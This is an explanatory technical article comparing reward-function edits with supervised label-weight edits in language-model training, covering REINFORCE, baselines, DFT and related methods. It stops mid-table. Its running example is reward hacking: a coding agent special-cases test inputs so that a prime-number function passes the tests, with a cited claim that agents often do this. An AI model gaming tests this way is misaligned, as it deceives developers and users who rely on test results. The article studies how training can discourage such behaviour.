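# When Changing a Reward Function Is Equivalent to Supervised Updates on Individual Actions

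## What is being changed when a reward or a label is edited?

Developers have two main ways of training an AI model to act. In reinforcement learning, they provide a reward function that scores behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In supervised learning, they provide examples of what to do in particular situations, and the algorithm makes those examples more likely. Both methods raise and lower the probability of particular actions in particular situations. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour can therefore change the scores or directly change the training signal on the unwanted actions, and sometimes the two changes have exactly the same effect on the model.

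People infer a model's goals from how developers trained it. They may expect a model trained on rewards to pursue reward and a model trained on examples to imitate. If both methods can change the model in identical ways, the name of the training method is weak evidence for either expectation.

### States, actions and returns

OpenAI's teaching page *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* sets out the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A *state* s is a complete description of the situation, and an *action* a is something the model can do in it. The *policy* π is the model seen as a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, so π(a|s) is the probability of a in s. In a neural network, those probabilities depend on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions. A *state-action pair* is a single step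 of a trajectory, made up of a state and the action taken in it.

The *reward* rₜ is the score for step t. Reinforcement learning tries to increase the expected *return*, which adds up the rewards from a given step onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 to the present return, and with γ = 1 it adds 1.

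Three further quantities compare actions with one another. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the policy chooses every action from there on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the model takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A coding model is halfway through writing a function and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes the tests. If its programs pass 40% of the time from this point, V is 0.4. If a certain next line would raise that to 70%, the line has a Q of 0.7 and an advantage of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. V is the average of Q over the policy's own choices, so the advantages in any state average to zero. The advantages also change with the policy. Once the model writes the good line almost every time, V rises towards 0.7 and the line's advantage falls towards zero, even though the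 reward stays the same.

### Text as actions

*CPGD* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, defines two ways to fit a language model into this scheme. At the response level, the prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and the episode ends after that action. This kind of one-step problem is called a contextual bandit. At the token level, each token (a word or fragment of a word) is an action, and the state is all the text so far. The state and action together determine the next state, which is the old text plus the new token. *From r to Q* (2024) uses both descriptions for the same data, the bandit description for complete answers and the token description for sequences.

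The two fit together neatly. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎)

where x is the prompt and y the response. Pushing a whole response up by some amount is therefore the same as pushing each of its tokens up by that amount. The descriptions come apart only when an algorithm gives different numbers to different tokens of one response. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with two responses that score 3 and 1. A response-level method subtracts the average, 2, and assigns +1 to every token of the better response and −1 to every token of the worse. A token-level method, which needs a learned estimate of V, might assign the better response's tokens 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5.

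Lambert also explains that nearly all training of language models on human feedback sets γ to 1 because the reward applies to the whole response, and discounting would give some tokens less credit than others for no principled reason. Lambert expects discounting may matter again for agents that take long series of real steps, such as running code or browsing. By contrast, Thinking Machines sets γ to 0 in *On-Policy Distillation*, where a stronger model grades each token that a weaker one writes, so the credit for each token depends only on its own grade.

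### Supervised fine-tuning and label weights

*Supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, trains a model to raise the log-probability of given responses. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −Σ log π(a|s)

where the sum runs over the tokens a in the training responses, each with the text s that precedes it. Reducing the loss means moving the parameters along the sum of the gradients ∇log π(a|s). Each of these is the direction in which the log-probability of a in s rises fastest.

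*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes the same gradient as ∇π(a|s) divided by π(a|s), which shows that it gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, express this in terms of logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The gradient with respect to the given token's logit is 1 − π(a|s), so it is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.05 for one with probability 0.95. An improbable token may contain something the model has yet to learn or may be a mistake in the data, and SFT gives it the same weight in either case.

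One way to treat such cases differently is to multiply each gradient by a number w, the *label weight*, giving w∇log π(a|s). Ordinary SFT sets w to 1. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) writes this 1 explicitly and interprets it as a constant advantage, because the basic reinforcement learning update has the same form, with an advantage in place of w. The similarity also appears in training software. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, documentation for a commercial training service, a supervised example has a list of tokens and a matching list of "weights", 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response. A reinforcement learning example has tokens and a matching list of "advantages", where a 0 again drops a token from training, plus the log-probabilities the tokens had when the model produced them.

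Those log-probabilities are included because the source of the data matters. *On-policy* data are samples from the current policy. *Off-policy* data come from any other source, such as a human writer, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. Thinking Machines compares on-policy reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is who won. It compares off-policy imitation to watching a grandmaster play in positions a novice seldom reaches. SFT usually uses off-policy data. Reinforcement learning is on-policy in theory, though Lambert notes that real systems generally train on samples from a slightly outdated policy.

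A pair's frequency in a batch scales its total update, just as its weight does. A pair that appears twice with weight 1 gets the same total update as a pair that appears once with weight 2, and a pair that never appears gets no direct update. With on-policy data, these frequencies depend on the model's own action probabilities, so they change as it learns.

### Discouraging one response

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the nth prime number, and the tests try n = 1, 5 and 10. A program passes if it returns 2, 11 and 29 for those inputs, even if it returns nonsense for all others. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that modern coding agents often hard-code solutions to tests, and that training can reinforce this behavior because hard-coded solutions score well.

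A developer who spots such a response can delete it from the data, which sets its label weight to 0, or give it a negative weight, so that training makes it less likely. The developer can also replace it with an honest program, which moves the weight onto other tokens. Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* documents a loss that can split the weight at one position among several candidate tokens. These are all *label edits*, direct changes to the training signal on individual state-action pairs. A *reward edit* changes the function that assigns scores, for instance by adding a penalty for special-casing the tests, and the learning algorithm then determines the label weights.

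The sign of a token's weight determines whether training pushes the model towards that token or away from it. Li and colleagues examined several published methods for reweighting tokens in SFT and found that the representative ones use only weights of zero or more. These weights can change the strength of the push towards a token in the data, but cannot reverse it.

Suppose the current policy produces four responses to the prime-number prompt with equal probability, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. Three of the four pass, so V is 0.75. The table shows the label weights when the algorithm uses advantages as weights, before any edit and after three different edits.

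| Response | No edit | Response deleted | Its weight lowered by 1 | Its reward lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program A | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Honest program B | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Special-cased program | +0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| Failing program | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.50 |

Because the penalty lowers V, the reward edit changes every row, including those for programs nobody complained about. The last two columns still differ by 0.25 in every row. Lambert gives an identity showing that adding a constant to the weight of every action in a state does not change the average update, provided the samples come from the current policy. The hand-set weight and the penalty therefore have the same expected effect on the parameters.

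Deletion has a different effect, which is weaker than a developer might expect. If the model had one adjustable score per response, the special-cased program would still become slightly more likely after being deleted, because the update lowers the failing program's probability and the special-cased program gains some of what is lost.

### Three senses of "equivalent"

Two training procedures can be equivalent in at least three senses. They make the *same update* if their expected parameter changes are identical at one given policy. They have the *same objective* if they optimize the same function throughout training. They have the *same optimum* if they share the same best policies, regardless of how training reaches them.

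Deleting a response and penalizing it can produce the same update without defining the same objective. At the policy in the table, deleting the special-cased program has the same expected effect as lowering its reward by 0.25, its advantage. Later in training, when 95% of responses pass, its advantage and the matching penalty are only 0.05. Some penalty therefore reproduces the deletion at each step, but no fixed penalty does so throughout training. Li and colleagues give a similar caution about their general formula, which holds the weights at their current values while the software computes the gradient, so two losses can have the same gradient without being the same function.

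If two procedures make the same update at every policy, they also have the same objective and optimum, because functions with the same gradient everywhere differ by at most a constant and so reach their maxima at the same policies. This assumes that the updates are the gradient of some function, which is not true of every rule for setting weights.

Sharing an optimal policy guarantees much less. Suppose one reward for the prime-number task gives 1 to an honest program, 0.9 to a special-cased one and 0 to a failure, while another gives 1, 0 and 0. Under both, the best policy is to write an honest program every time. But if the starting policy produces the three kinds equally often, the special-cased program has an advantage of +0.27 under the first reward and −0.33 under the second, so early training makes it more likely under the first and less likely under the second. A run that stops early,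 or a model that rarely finds honest solutions, could therefore end up special-casing under the first reward but not the second.

SFT and reinforcement learning can be related in the same way. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard result using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that depends on the order of the two. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty of strength β for drifting from the initial policy π₀, the best policy π* has probabilities proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). SFT on samples from π* minimises KL(π*‖π), while the reinforcement learning objective minimises KL(π‖π*). Both divergences are zero only when π equals π*, so a model flexible enough to match π* has the same optimum either way.

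The routes to π* can be very different. Suppose there are two possible responses and π* picks the first with probability 0.9. If the model currently picks it with probability 0.01, the gradient on that response's log-odds is 0.89 for the supervised objective and about 0.07 for the reinforcement learning objective, before any scaling by β. The second gradient is small because the reinforcement learner rarely samples that response. At a current probability of 0.5, the reinforcement learning gradient is the larger of the two, at 0.55 compared with 0.40.

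The shared optimum also depends on the demonstrations coming from π*. One of the SFT variants that Chen and colleagues tested used demonstrations from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and there is no reason to think that model's answers follow the distribution that the reward and the drift penalty define.

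## When is a reinforcement learning step the same as a supervised step?

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both use the gradient ∇log π(a|s), but they take actions from different sources and weight them differently. The two steps point in exactly the same direction when the dataset consists of the model's own successes. With data from another source, some reward still reproduces the supervised step, but that reward changes whenever the model does.

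### The REINFORCE update

Ronald Williams published the algorithm REINFORCE in 1992, and many later policy gradient methods refine it. Take a single state in which the policy picks action a with probability π(a) and earns a fixed reward r(a). The expected reward is

J = Σ π(a) r(a)

The parameters affect π but not r, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

A learner usually cannot compute this sum, because it would need the reward of every possible action. It can estimate the sum by sampling if each term carries a factor of π(a), and the log-derivative identity supplies one. By the chain rule, ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), so ∇π(a) = π(a)∇log π(a), and

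∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[r(a) ∇log π(a)]

The policy gradient is an expectation over actions sampled from the current policy. Each sampled action a contributes r(a)∇log π(a), which is the SFT gradient for that action weighted by its reward.

The same argument applies to whole trajectories. A trajectory's probability is the product of its action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's parameters. Every action in the trajectory then has the total reward as its weight. Since an action cannot affect earlier rewards, the return from that step onwards can replace the total reward without changing the expected gradient.

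Suppose a policy has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which a softmax computes from three logits. The reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the others. If the policy samples action a, the gradient of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) with respect to the logit of a and −π(b) with respect to the logit of any other action b. Sampling the first action therefore contributes (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). This happens half the time, and the other actions contribute nothing because their reward is 0, so the expected gradient is (0.25, −0.15, −0.10).

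### Subtracting a baseline

Practical algorithms rarely use the raw reward as the weight. They first subtract a baseline b(s), a number that may depend on the state but not on the sampled action. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) includes a short proof that this leaves the expected update unchanged:

E[∇log π(a|s)] = Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and multiplying zero by b(s) changes nothing. In the three-action example, a baseline of 0.5 gives these contributions:

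| Sampled action | Probability | Weight | ∇log π | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | +0.5 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0.125, −0.075, −0.050) |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (0.075, −0.105, 0.030) |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.5 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | (0.050, 0.030, −0.080) |

The last column adds up to (0.25, −0.15, −0.10), as before. The baseline reduces the variance of a single-sample estimate, summed over the three logits, from 0.095 to 0.060.

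Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for language models, samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It divides each reward's difference from this baseline by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes how much each prompt counts. *Distill Where You Fail* notes that a prompt gives no gradient when every response to it earns the same reward.

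Subtracting a constant makes no difference in on-policy training, but the proof requires the samples to come from π. If a supervised dataset always contains the third action, subtracting 0.5 from its weight of 1 halves the update, and subtracting 1 removes it.

### Training only on successes

The exact equivalence follows almost immediately for rewards of 0 and 1. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove it for language models. Suppose the model produces N responses, of which N₊ earn a reward of 1. The REINFORCE estimate is

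(1/N) Σ Rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Failures have R = 0 and vanish from the sum. What remains is

(N₊/N) × (1/N₊) Σ ∇log π(yᵢ|xᵢ), summed over the successes

The part after the multiplication sign is the SFT step on the successful responses. The reinforcement learning update is this step multiplied by the success rate, N₊/N, so the two have the same direction but different lengths. In the three-action example, half of all samples are kept, and multiplying the SFT step on them, (0.5, −0.3, −0.2), by 0.5 again gives (0.25, −0.15, −0.10).

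The result applies to one step on fresh samples. Suppose the first two actions both earn 1. The first REINFORCE step is (0.10, 0.06, −0.16), and the first SFT step on the kept samples is the same after scaling. If SFT continues on that fixed set, the probabilities settle at the proportions in the data, 0.625 and 0.375. REINFORCE draws new samples at every step, and the more common of the two correct actions gets the larger update, so the ratio between them keeps growing. Both procedures end with a policy that always succeeds, but they follow different objectives along the way.

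*Success Can Still Fail* (2026) describes a related 2025 result by Qin and Springenberg that SFT on successes maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The bound follows from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the data were collected. The two sides have the same value and slope at u = 1, so the bound matches the reward objective at the policy that produced the data and falls below it elsewhere. If the policy in the original example raises the first action's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, its expected reward is 0.8 but the bound is only 0.5 × (1 + log 1.6) ≈ 0.74.

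Corrêa and colleagues also tested repeated filtering. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains and fine-tuned it on its valid solutions. After five rounds, the average number of solved tasks had risen from 52 to 154 in Blocksworld, from 41 to about 206 in Rovers and from about 33 to 97 in Sokoban. In Blocksworld, training without the filter reached only about 79, even though it used 4,017 responses in the fifth round, compared with 356 for the filtered version. Most of the useful information therefore came from the selection, as it would from a reward.

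Unlike the theorem, the experiment kept solutions from earlier rounds and at most one solution per task, preferring the shortest. In REINFORCE, a task that the model solves 90% of the time supplies nine times as many successes as one it solves 10% of the time, whereas keeping one solution per task makes the two count equally. Preferring shorter solutions also adds a second criterion to the 0/1 reward.

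### What negative weights add

Unlike the filtered update, which has no negative weights, the update with a baseline has many. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a supervised step raises the target token and lowers every other token in the vocabulary. A negative weight does the reverse. With a weight of −1 on the third action, the gradient is (0.5, 0.3, −0.8), so the most probable alternative gets the largest boost, whether or not it is right.

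In on-policy training, a negative weight need not add a new direction to the expected update. Adding a large enough constant to every weight in a state makes them all positive, and by the baseline argument the expected update stays the same. For 0/1 rewards with the success rate p as the baseline, successes contribute a fraction 1 − p of the expected update and failures contribute the remaining p. At a success rate of 90%, dropping the failures would shrink the expected update for that prompt to a tenth of its size without changing its direction. This doesn't hold for individual batches, because a sampled failure identifies a particular response to avoid.

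Negative weights are more dangerous on a fixed dataset. When all weights are positive, Σ w log π(a) is the log-likelihood of a dataset that contains each action in proportion to its weight, and it is highest when the policy's probabilities match those proportions. Negative weights don't fit this interpretation, because a dataset can't contain an action a negative number of times. A weight of −0.5 adds −0.5 log π(a) to the objective. This term is 0.80 when π(a) is 0.2 and 3.45 when π(a) is 0.001, and it grows without bound as π(a) approaches zero. Training can therefore keep improving the objective by suppressing that action, whatever happens to the rest of the policy.

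On-policy sampling limits the damage from negative weights because the model samples an action less often as its probability falls. Once the third action has a probability of 0.001, the model samples it on average once in a thousand attempts, so the average push on its logit is about −0.001 per attempt. A fixed dataset that includes the action with a weight of −1 still pushes its logit by −0.999 each time the action appears.

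### Demonstrations as rewards of 1/π

Most SFT data come from people or other models, so the exact result does not apply. Importance weighting offers another way to compare the two updates. It rewrites an average over one distribution as an average over a second distribution, multiplying each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, apply this to a demonstrated action a*:

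∇log π(a*) = Σ π(a) × (1[a = a*] / π(a)) × ∇log π(a)

The indicator 1[a = a*] equals 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for every other action. The right-hand side is a REINFORCE update with a reward of 1/π(a*) for the demonstrated action and 0 for any other.

Suppose the demonstration is the third action in the example, which has probability 0.2. The implied reward is then 5. An on-policy learner samples this action 20% of the time, so its expected update is 0.2 × 5 × (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) = (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8), which is the SFT gradient. As training raises the action's probability, the implied reward falls to 2 at a probability of 0.5 and to 1.11 at 0.9.

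A fixed reward of 5 would match SFT only at the starting policy. When the probability of the third action, a*, reaches 0.5, the fixed reward raises its logit by 1.25, while SFT raises it by 0.5. The updates differ because training with the fixed reward maximizes 5π(a*), while SFT maximizes log π(a*). Both objectives are highest when the policy always takes the third action.

For long responses, the equality holds mathematically but not in practice. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Its implied reward is nearly 5 billion, but a reinforcement learner would almost never sample the response and receive that reward. SFT gets the same expected update without search because the dataset supplies the response.

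Corrêa and colleagues extend the argument to a mixture of new and old successful responses. If a fraction λ comes from an older policy π_β, they give the effective reward for a success as proportional to

(1 − λ) + λ π_β(y|x) / π(y|x)

The derivation leaves out the ratio of the two policies' overall success rates, which should multiply the second term. Even when those success rates are equal, the effective reward is no longer just 0 or 1. With λ = 0.5, a successful response has an effective reward of 1.5 if it was twice as probable under the old policy as under the current one, and 0.75 if it was half as probable. Old data therefore pull the model back towards successful responses it has since made less likely. Corrêa and colleagues describe the whole procedure as REINFORCE with binary rewards, but that description is exact only for the fresh samples.

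### Is 1/π really a reward?

The reward for an action in a given state ordinarily does not depend on how likely the policy was to choose it. The implied reward of SFT does, because it is 1/π(a*) for the demonstrated action a* and zero for any other action. Its expected value is therefore π(a*) × 1/π(a*) = 1 for every policy that gives the demonstration nonzero probability, so a model that copies the demonstration 1% of the time scores the same as one that copies it 99% of the time. SFT still improves the model because the gradient calculation treats 1/π(a*) as a constant, even though it changes at the next step.

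*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) calls this dependence "policy-entanglement". The paper splits a reasoning model's policy into one part that writes tokens and another that makes decisions such as when to stop. Under SFT, the implied value of an action in either part contains the inverse probabilities of actions in the other. Changing one part therefore changes the apparent value of actions in the other, even if the task and the demonstrations stay the same.

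More than one choice of reward gives the same supervised gradient. *Distill Where You Fail* uses a constant advantage of 1 and attributes the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning to the source of the data. The 1/π account treats the data as if the model had produced it and puts the difference into the reward. Because the parameter change is the same, we cannot tell from it alone which reward the model was "really" trained on. Wu and colleagues call their reinforcement learning description "solely" a "theoretical lens".

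### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues used this lens to design a new training method. They argue that the 1/π factor produces excessively large gradients on improbable tokens and makes SFT generalise poorly. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability of that token. The software treats the multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient, which becomes

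π(a*) ∇log π(a*) = ∇π(a*)

DFT thus follows the gradient of the reference token's probability, whereas SFT follows the gradient of its log-probability. The DFT update equals the expected REINFORCE update for a reward of 1 when the model's next token matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Unlike 1/π, this reward does not change as the model changes. It still applies to only one token at a time, because the preceding text comes from the dataset.

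*One-Token Rollout* (2025) samples several tokens from the model at each position and rewards those that match the reference. The fraction that match estimates π(a*), so the method reduces to DFT when wrong tokens get zero reward. Unlike DFT, it can also penalise wrong tokens.

The argument about large gradients is less convincing than the algebra, because the factor 1/π multiplies ∇π, which shrinks as π does. The derivative of π with respect to the reference token's logit is π(1 − π), so the SFT gradient for that logit has magnitude 1 − π, which never exceeds 1.

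| Probability of reference token | Implied SFT reward | SFT push on its logit | DFT push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT hardly changes the push on probable tokens and almost eliminates it on improbable ones. This helps if the improbable tokens are mistakes or matters of style, and hurts if they contain what the model needs to learn.

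*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes this effect as a change in the target probabilities. SFT on the third action sets the targets to (0, 0, 1). DFT's gradient equals the SFT gradient with targets of (0.40, 0.24, 0.36), a modest shift from the current probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). As the third action's probability rises, its target moves towards 1.

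The fixed reward also makes DFT favor the most common continuation when the data contain several for the same text. If 60% of examples continue with one token and 40% with another, SFT trains the model to reproduce that split. DFT in effect gives the tokens average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and the best policy for those rewards always chooses the first. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT eventually puts all probability on the most common token in the data.

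In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
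| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT also helped with code. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2 before training, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT. But on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. This is consistent with the table of gradients, since a model gives low probability to facts it does not know.

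Two results suggest that the repaired reward does not fully explain the gains. Wu and colleagues derive their correction for whole responses, but weighting by the probability of the whole response left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.75, slightly below its untrained score, and only the token-by-token version worked. They also trained the same model on its own correct answers. At the start of that training there is no 1/π distortion to remove, because the data already come from the model, so DFT's multiplier adds a preference for tokens that already have high probability. DFT still scored 35.43, compared with 23.97 for ordinary training on the model's correct answers and 32.00 for GRPO. Making likely tokens even more likely seems to account for at least part of the benefit.

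*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) justifies DFT differently, by showing that it corresponds to a tighter lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective than SFT does, as long as the model's probabilities vary across the training examples. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes DFT in reinforcement learning terms, where its multiplier cancels the 1/π and leaves an importance weight of 1. It also gives a supervised description, which treats that multiplier as one possible weight for each token's loss.

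### Do the gains hold up?

Later comparisons find much smaller gains, and sometimes losses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the same mathematics dataset. Over four benchmarks, DFT averages 29.4 and SFT 26.8. Wu and colleagues' figures for those benchmarks also average 29.4 for DFT, but only 16.0 for SFT. The gap shrinks from about 13 points to under 3 because the SFT baseline is stronger in the later comparison.

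A similar pattern appears in *GFT*, where Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same dataset. On AMC 2023 competition problems, Wu and colleagues report 18.75 for SFT and 38.13 for DFT, while Gan and colleagues report 31.25 and 36.40. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, DFT's advantage of almost 8 points in Wu and colleagues' results disappears in Gan and colleagues' results, with SFT at 23.99 and DFT at 23.75.

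The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, may explain some of the disagreement. Doubling every token's weight is roughly the same as doubling the learning rate, and DFT multiplies every weight by a number below 1. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, therefore searched for the best learning rate separately for each method. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B base model on solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

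| Test group | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 22.06 | 23.93 | 17.09 |
| General mathematics | 42.13 | 44.24 | 31.34 |

DFT made this model worse than before training. On an instruction-tuned version of the model, DFT and SFT performed almost equally in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival weighting method, so they had some interest in the outcome. Wu and colleagues had also varied the learning rate, and DFT beat SFT at all four values they tested with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so tuning alone does not resolve the disagreement.

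The model's prior ability is another likely factor. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested 8 models on 27 benchmarks in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They found that losses that give less weight to improbable tokens consistently beat SFT when the model was already strong in the subject. SFT won when the model was weak, and no method was consistently best in between. This fits DFT's success with models specialised in mathematics and its failure on unfamiliar facts. It may also explain the poor result with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

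*SED-SFT* (2026) found that DFT clearly beat the other methods after the supervised phase but left the model with too little variety for later reinforcement learning to improve it.

### Two methods that bring back the advantage

DFT fixes the implied reward at 1 but still learns only from the reference answer. Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), a method from Gan and colleagues, starts from the same 1/π analysis and also compares answers with each other. It collects eight responses to each problem: one from the dataset, three from a stronger model and four from the model in training. To get each response's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If five of the eight are correct, each correct response has an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29.

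GFT also limits the weight on improbable tokens. It multiplies a token's update by the token's probability when that probability is below a chosen threshold, as DFT does for all tokens. Above the threshold, it leaves the SFT gradient unchanged apart from weighting it by the advantage. This keeps more of the learning signal for moderately unlikely tokens than DFT does.

The baseline argument applies only to the four responses that the current model generates. For the other four, subtracting the average changes the expected update. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reference answer, whereas SFT would still make that answer more likely. GFT is therefore a hybrid method with its own rule for weighting labels.

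On six mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GFT averaged 54.9, compared with 49.7 for DFT, 49.4 for GRPO and 46.8 for SFT. GFT used 10,000 problems with eight responses each, while SFT used 100,000 single examples. GFT's advantage was less consistent with DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, where it scored 44.79 on the MATH benchmark and SFT scored 46.51.

Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning (OSW-FT) keeps the reference answer as the only target and changes how strongly the model learns from it. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, begin with REINFORCE for 0/1 rewards and use the success rate p as the baseline. The gradient then has two parts:

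∇J = p × E[(1 − p)∇log π | success] + (1 − p) × E[−p ∇log π | failure]

Wen and colleagues replace the first p with 1, because the dataset always supplies a correct answer, and drop the part for failures. They then substitute the reference answer for the model's own successes. This leaves the SFT gradient with a weight of 1 − p. They acknowledge that the result is "not an algebraic identity". The difference matters most on problems the model never solves, where REINFORCE has an expected gradient of zero and OSW-FT learns from the reference answer at full weight.

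In practice, OSW-FT estimates p from two attempts at each problem, so the weight is 1, 0.5 or 0, which on average equals the correct value of 1 − p. The weights still change with the policy, so Wen and colleagues freeze them between updates in their convergence proof. Their error bound includes an extra term that grows with the change in success rates from one update to the next.

Wen and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics problems. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4 on MATH-500 before training, 52.2 after SFT, 57.4 after OSW-FT and 59.4 after GRPO with eight attempts per problem. Most of OSW-FT's advantage over SFT came from avoiding the drop that SFT caused. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, OSW-FT and SFT both scored 24.2 on the same test, while GRPO scored 36.2.

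## Can every set of step-by-step weights be produced by some reward function?

In a single state, an action's weight is its reward minus a baseline. In a task with several steps, the weight on an early action also depends on what the model does later, so one reward can set the weights at many steps. Conversely, for any set of weights on individual steps, some reward function produces the same expected update at the current policy. Once the policy changes, that reward function and the original weights usually produce different updates.

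### Turning weights into a reward

Take any label weights w(s, a), one for each state-action pair. In each state, work out their average under the current policy, b(s) = Σ π(a|s) w(s, a), and subtract it:

r(s, a) = w(s, a) − b(s)

Now use r as the reward. Its average over the policy's actions is zero in every state, so the expected reward is zero at every future step, whatever state the model reaches. V(s) is a sum of these zeros, so it is zero everywhere. It follows that

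Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] = r(s, a)

where s′ is the next state. The advantage Q − V is then also r(s, a). An algorithm that weights each step by its advantage will use w(s, a) − b(s), and by the baseline argument this gives the same expected update as w(s, a). The result holds for any discount γ.

Suppose a policy chooses "up" and "down" equally often in two states, s₁ and s₂. Choosing "up" in s₁ leads to s₂, and every other choice ends the episode. A developer picks arbitrary weights of 3 for "up" and 1 for "down" in s₁, and 0 and 4 in s₂. Subtracting the average weight, which is 2 in both states, gives rewards of +1 and −1 in s₁, and −2 and +2 in s₂. Both states then have a value of zero, so the advantage of "up" in s₁ equals its reward, +1.

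If the developer skipped the subtraction and used the raw weights as rewards with γ = 1, s₂ would have a value of 2, and "up" in s₁ would have a Q of 3 + 2 = 5, against 1 for "down". The advantages in s₁ would then be ±2 instead of ±1, because "up" would get credit for leading to a state where all the weights happen to be high.

The argument covers deleting or reweighting the model's own samples. It can also cover other data if importance weighting corrects for how often each state-action pair appears, but no correction works for a state the model never reaches. A demonstration that starts from such a state can change the model in a way that no reward on the model's own runs can.

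### One reward, four weights

We can instead start from a reward, using the same two states and the same 50/50 policy. Choosing "up" in s₂ gives a reward of 1, every other action gives 0, and γ is 1. The value of s₂ is 0.5, so "up" in s₁ has a Q-value of 0.5 and "down" has a Q-value of 0, which makes V(s₁) 0.25. The single reward therefore determines all four weights, which are the advantages of ±0.25 in s₁ and ±0.5 in s₂.

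Suppose training then raises the probability of "up" in s₂ to 0.9 and leaves s₁ at 50/50. Reaching s₂ is now worth 0.9. The table compares the weights the reward implies with labels a developer froze at the start.

| State and action | Both, at the start | Reward, after the change | Frozen labels, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, up | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| s₁, down | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
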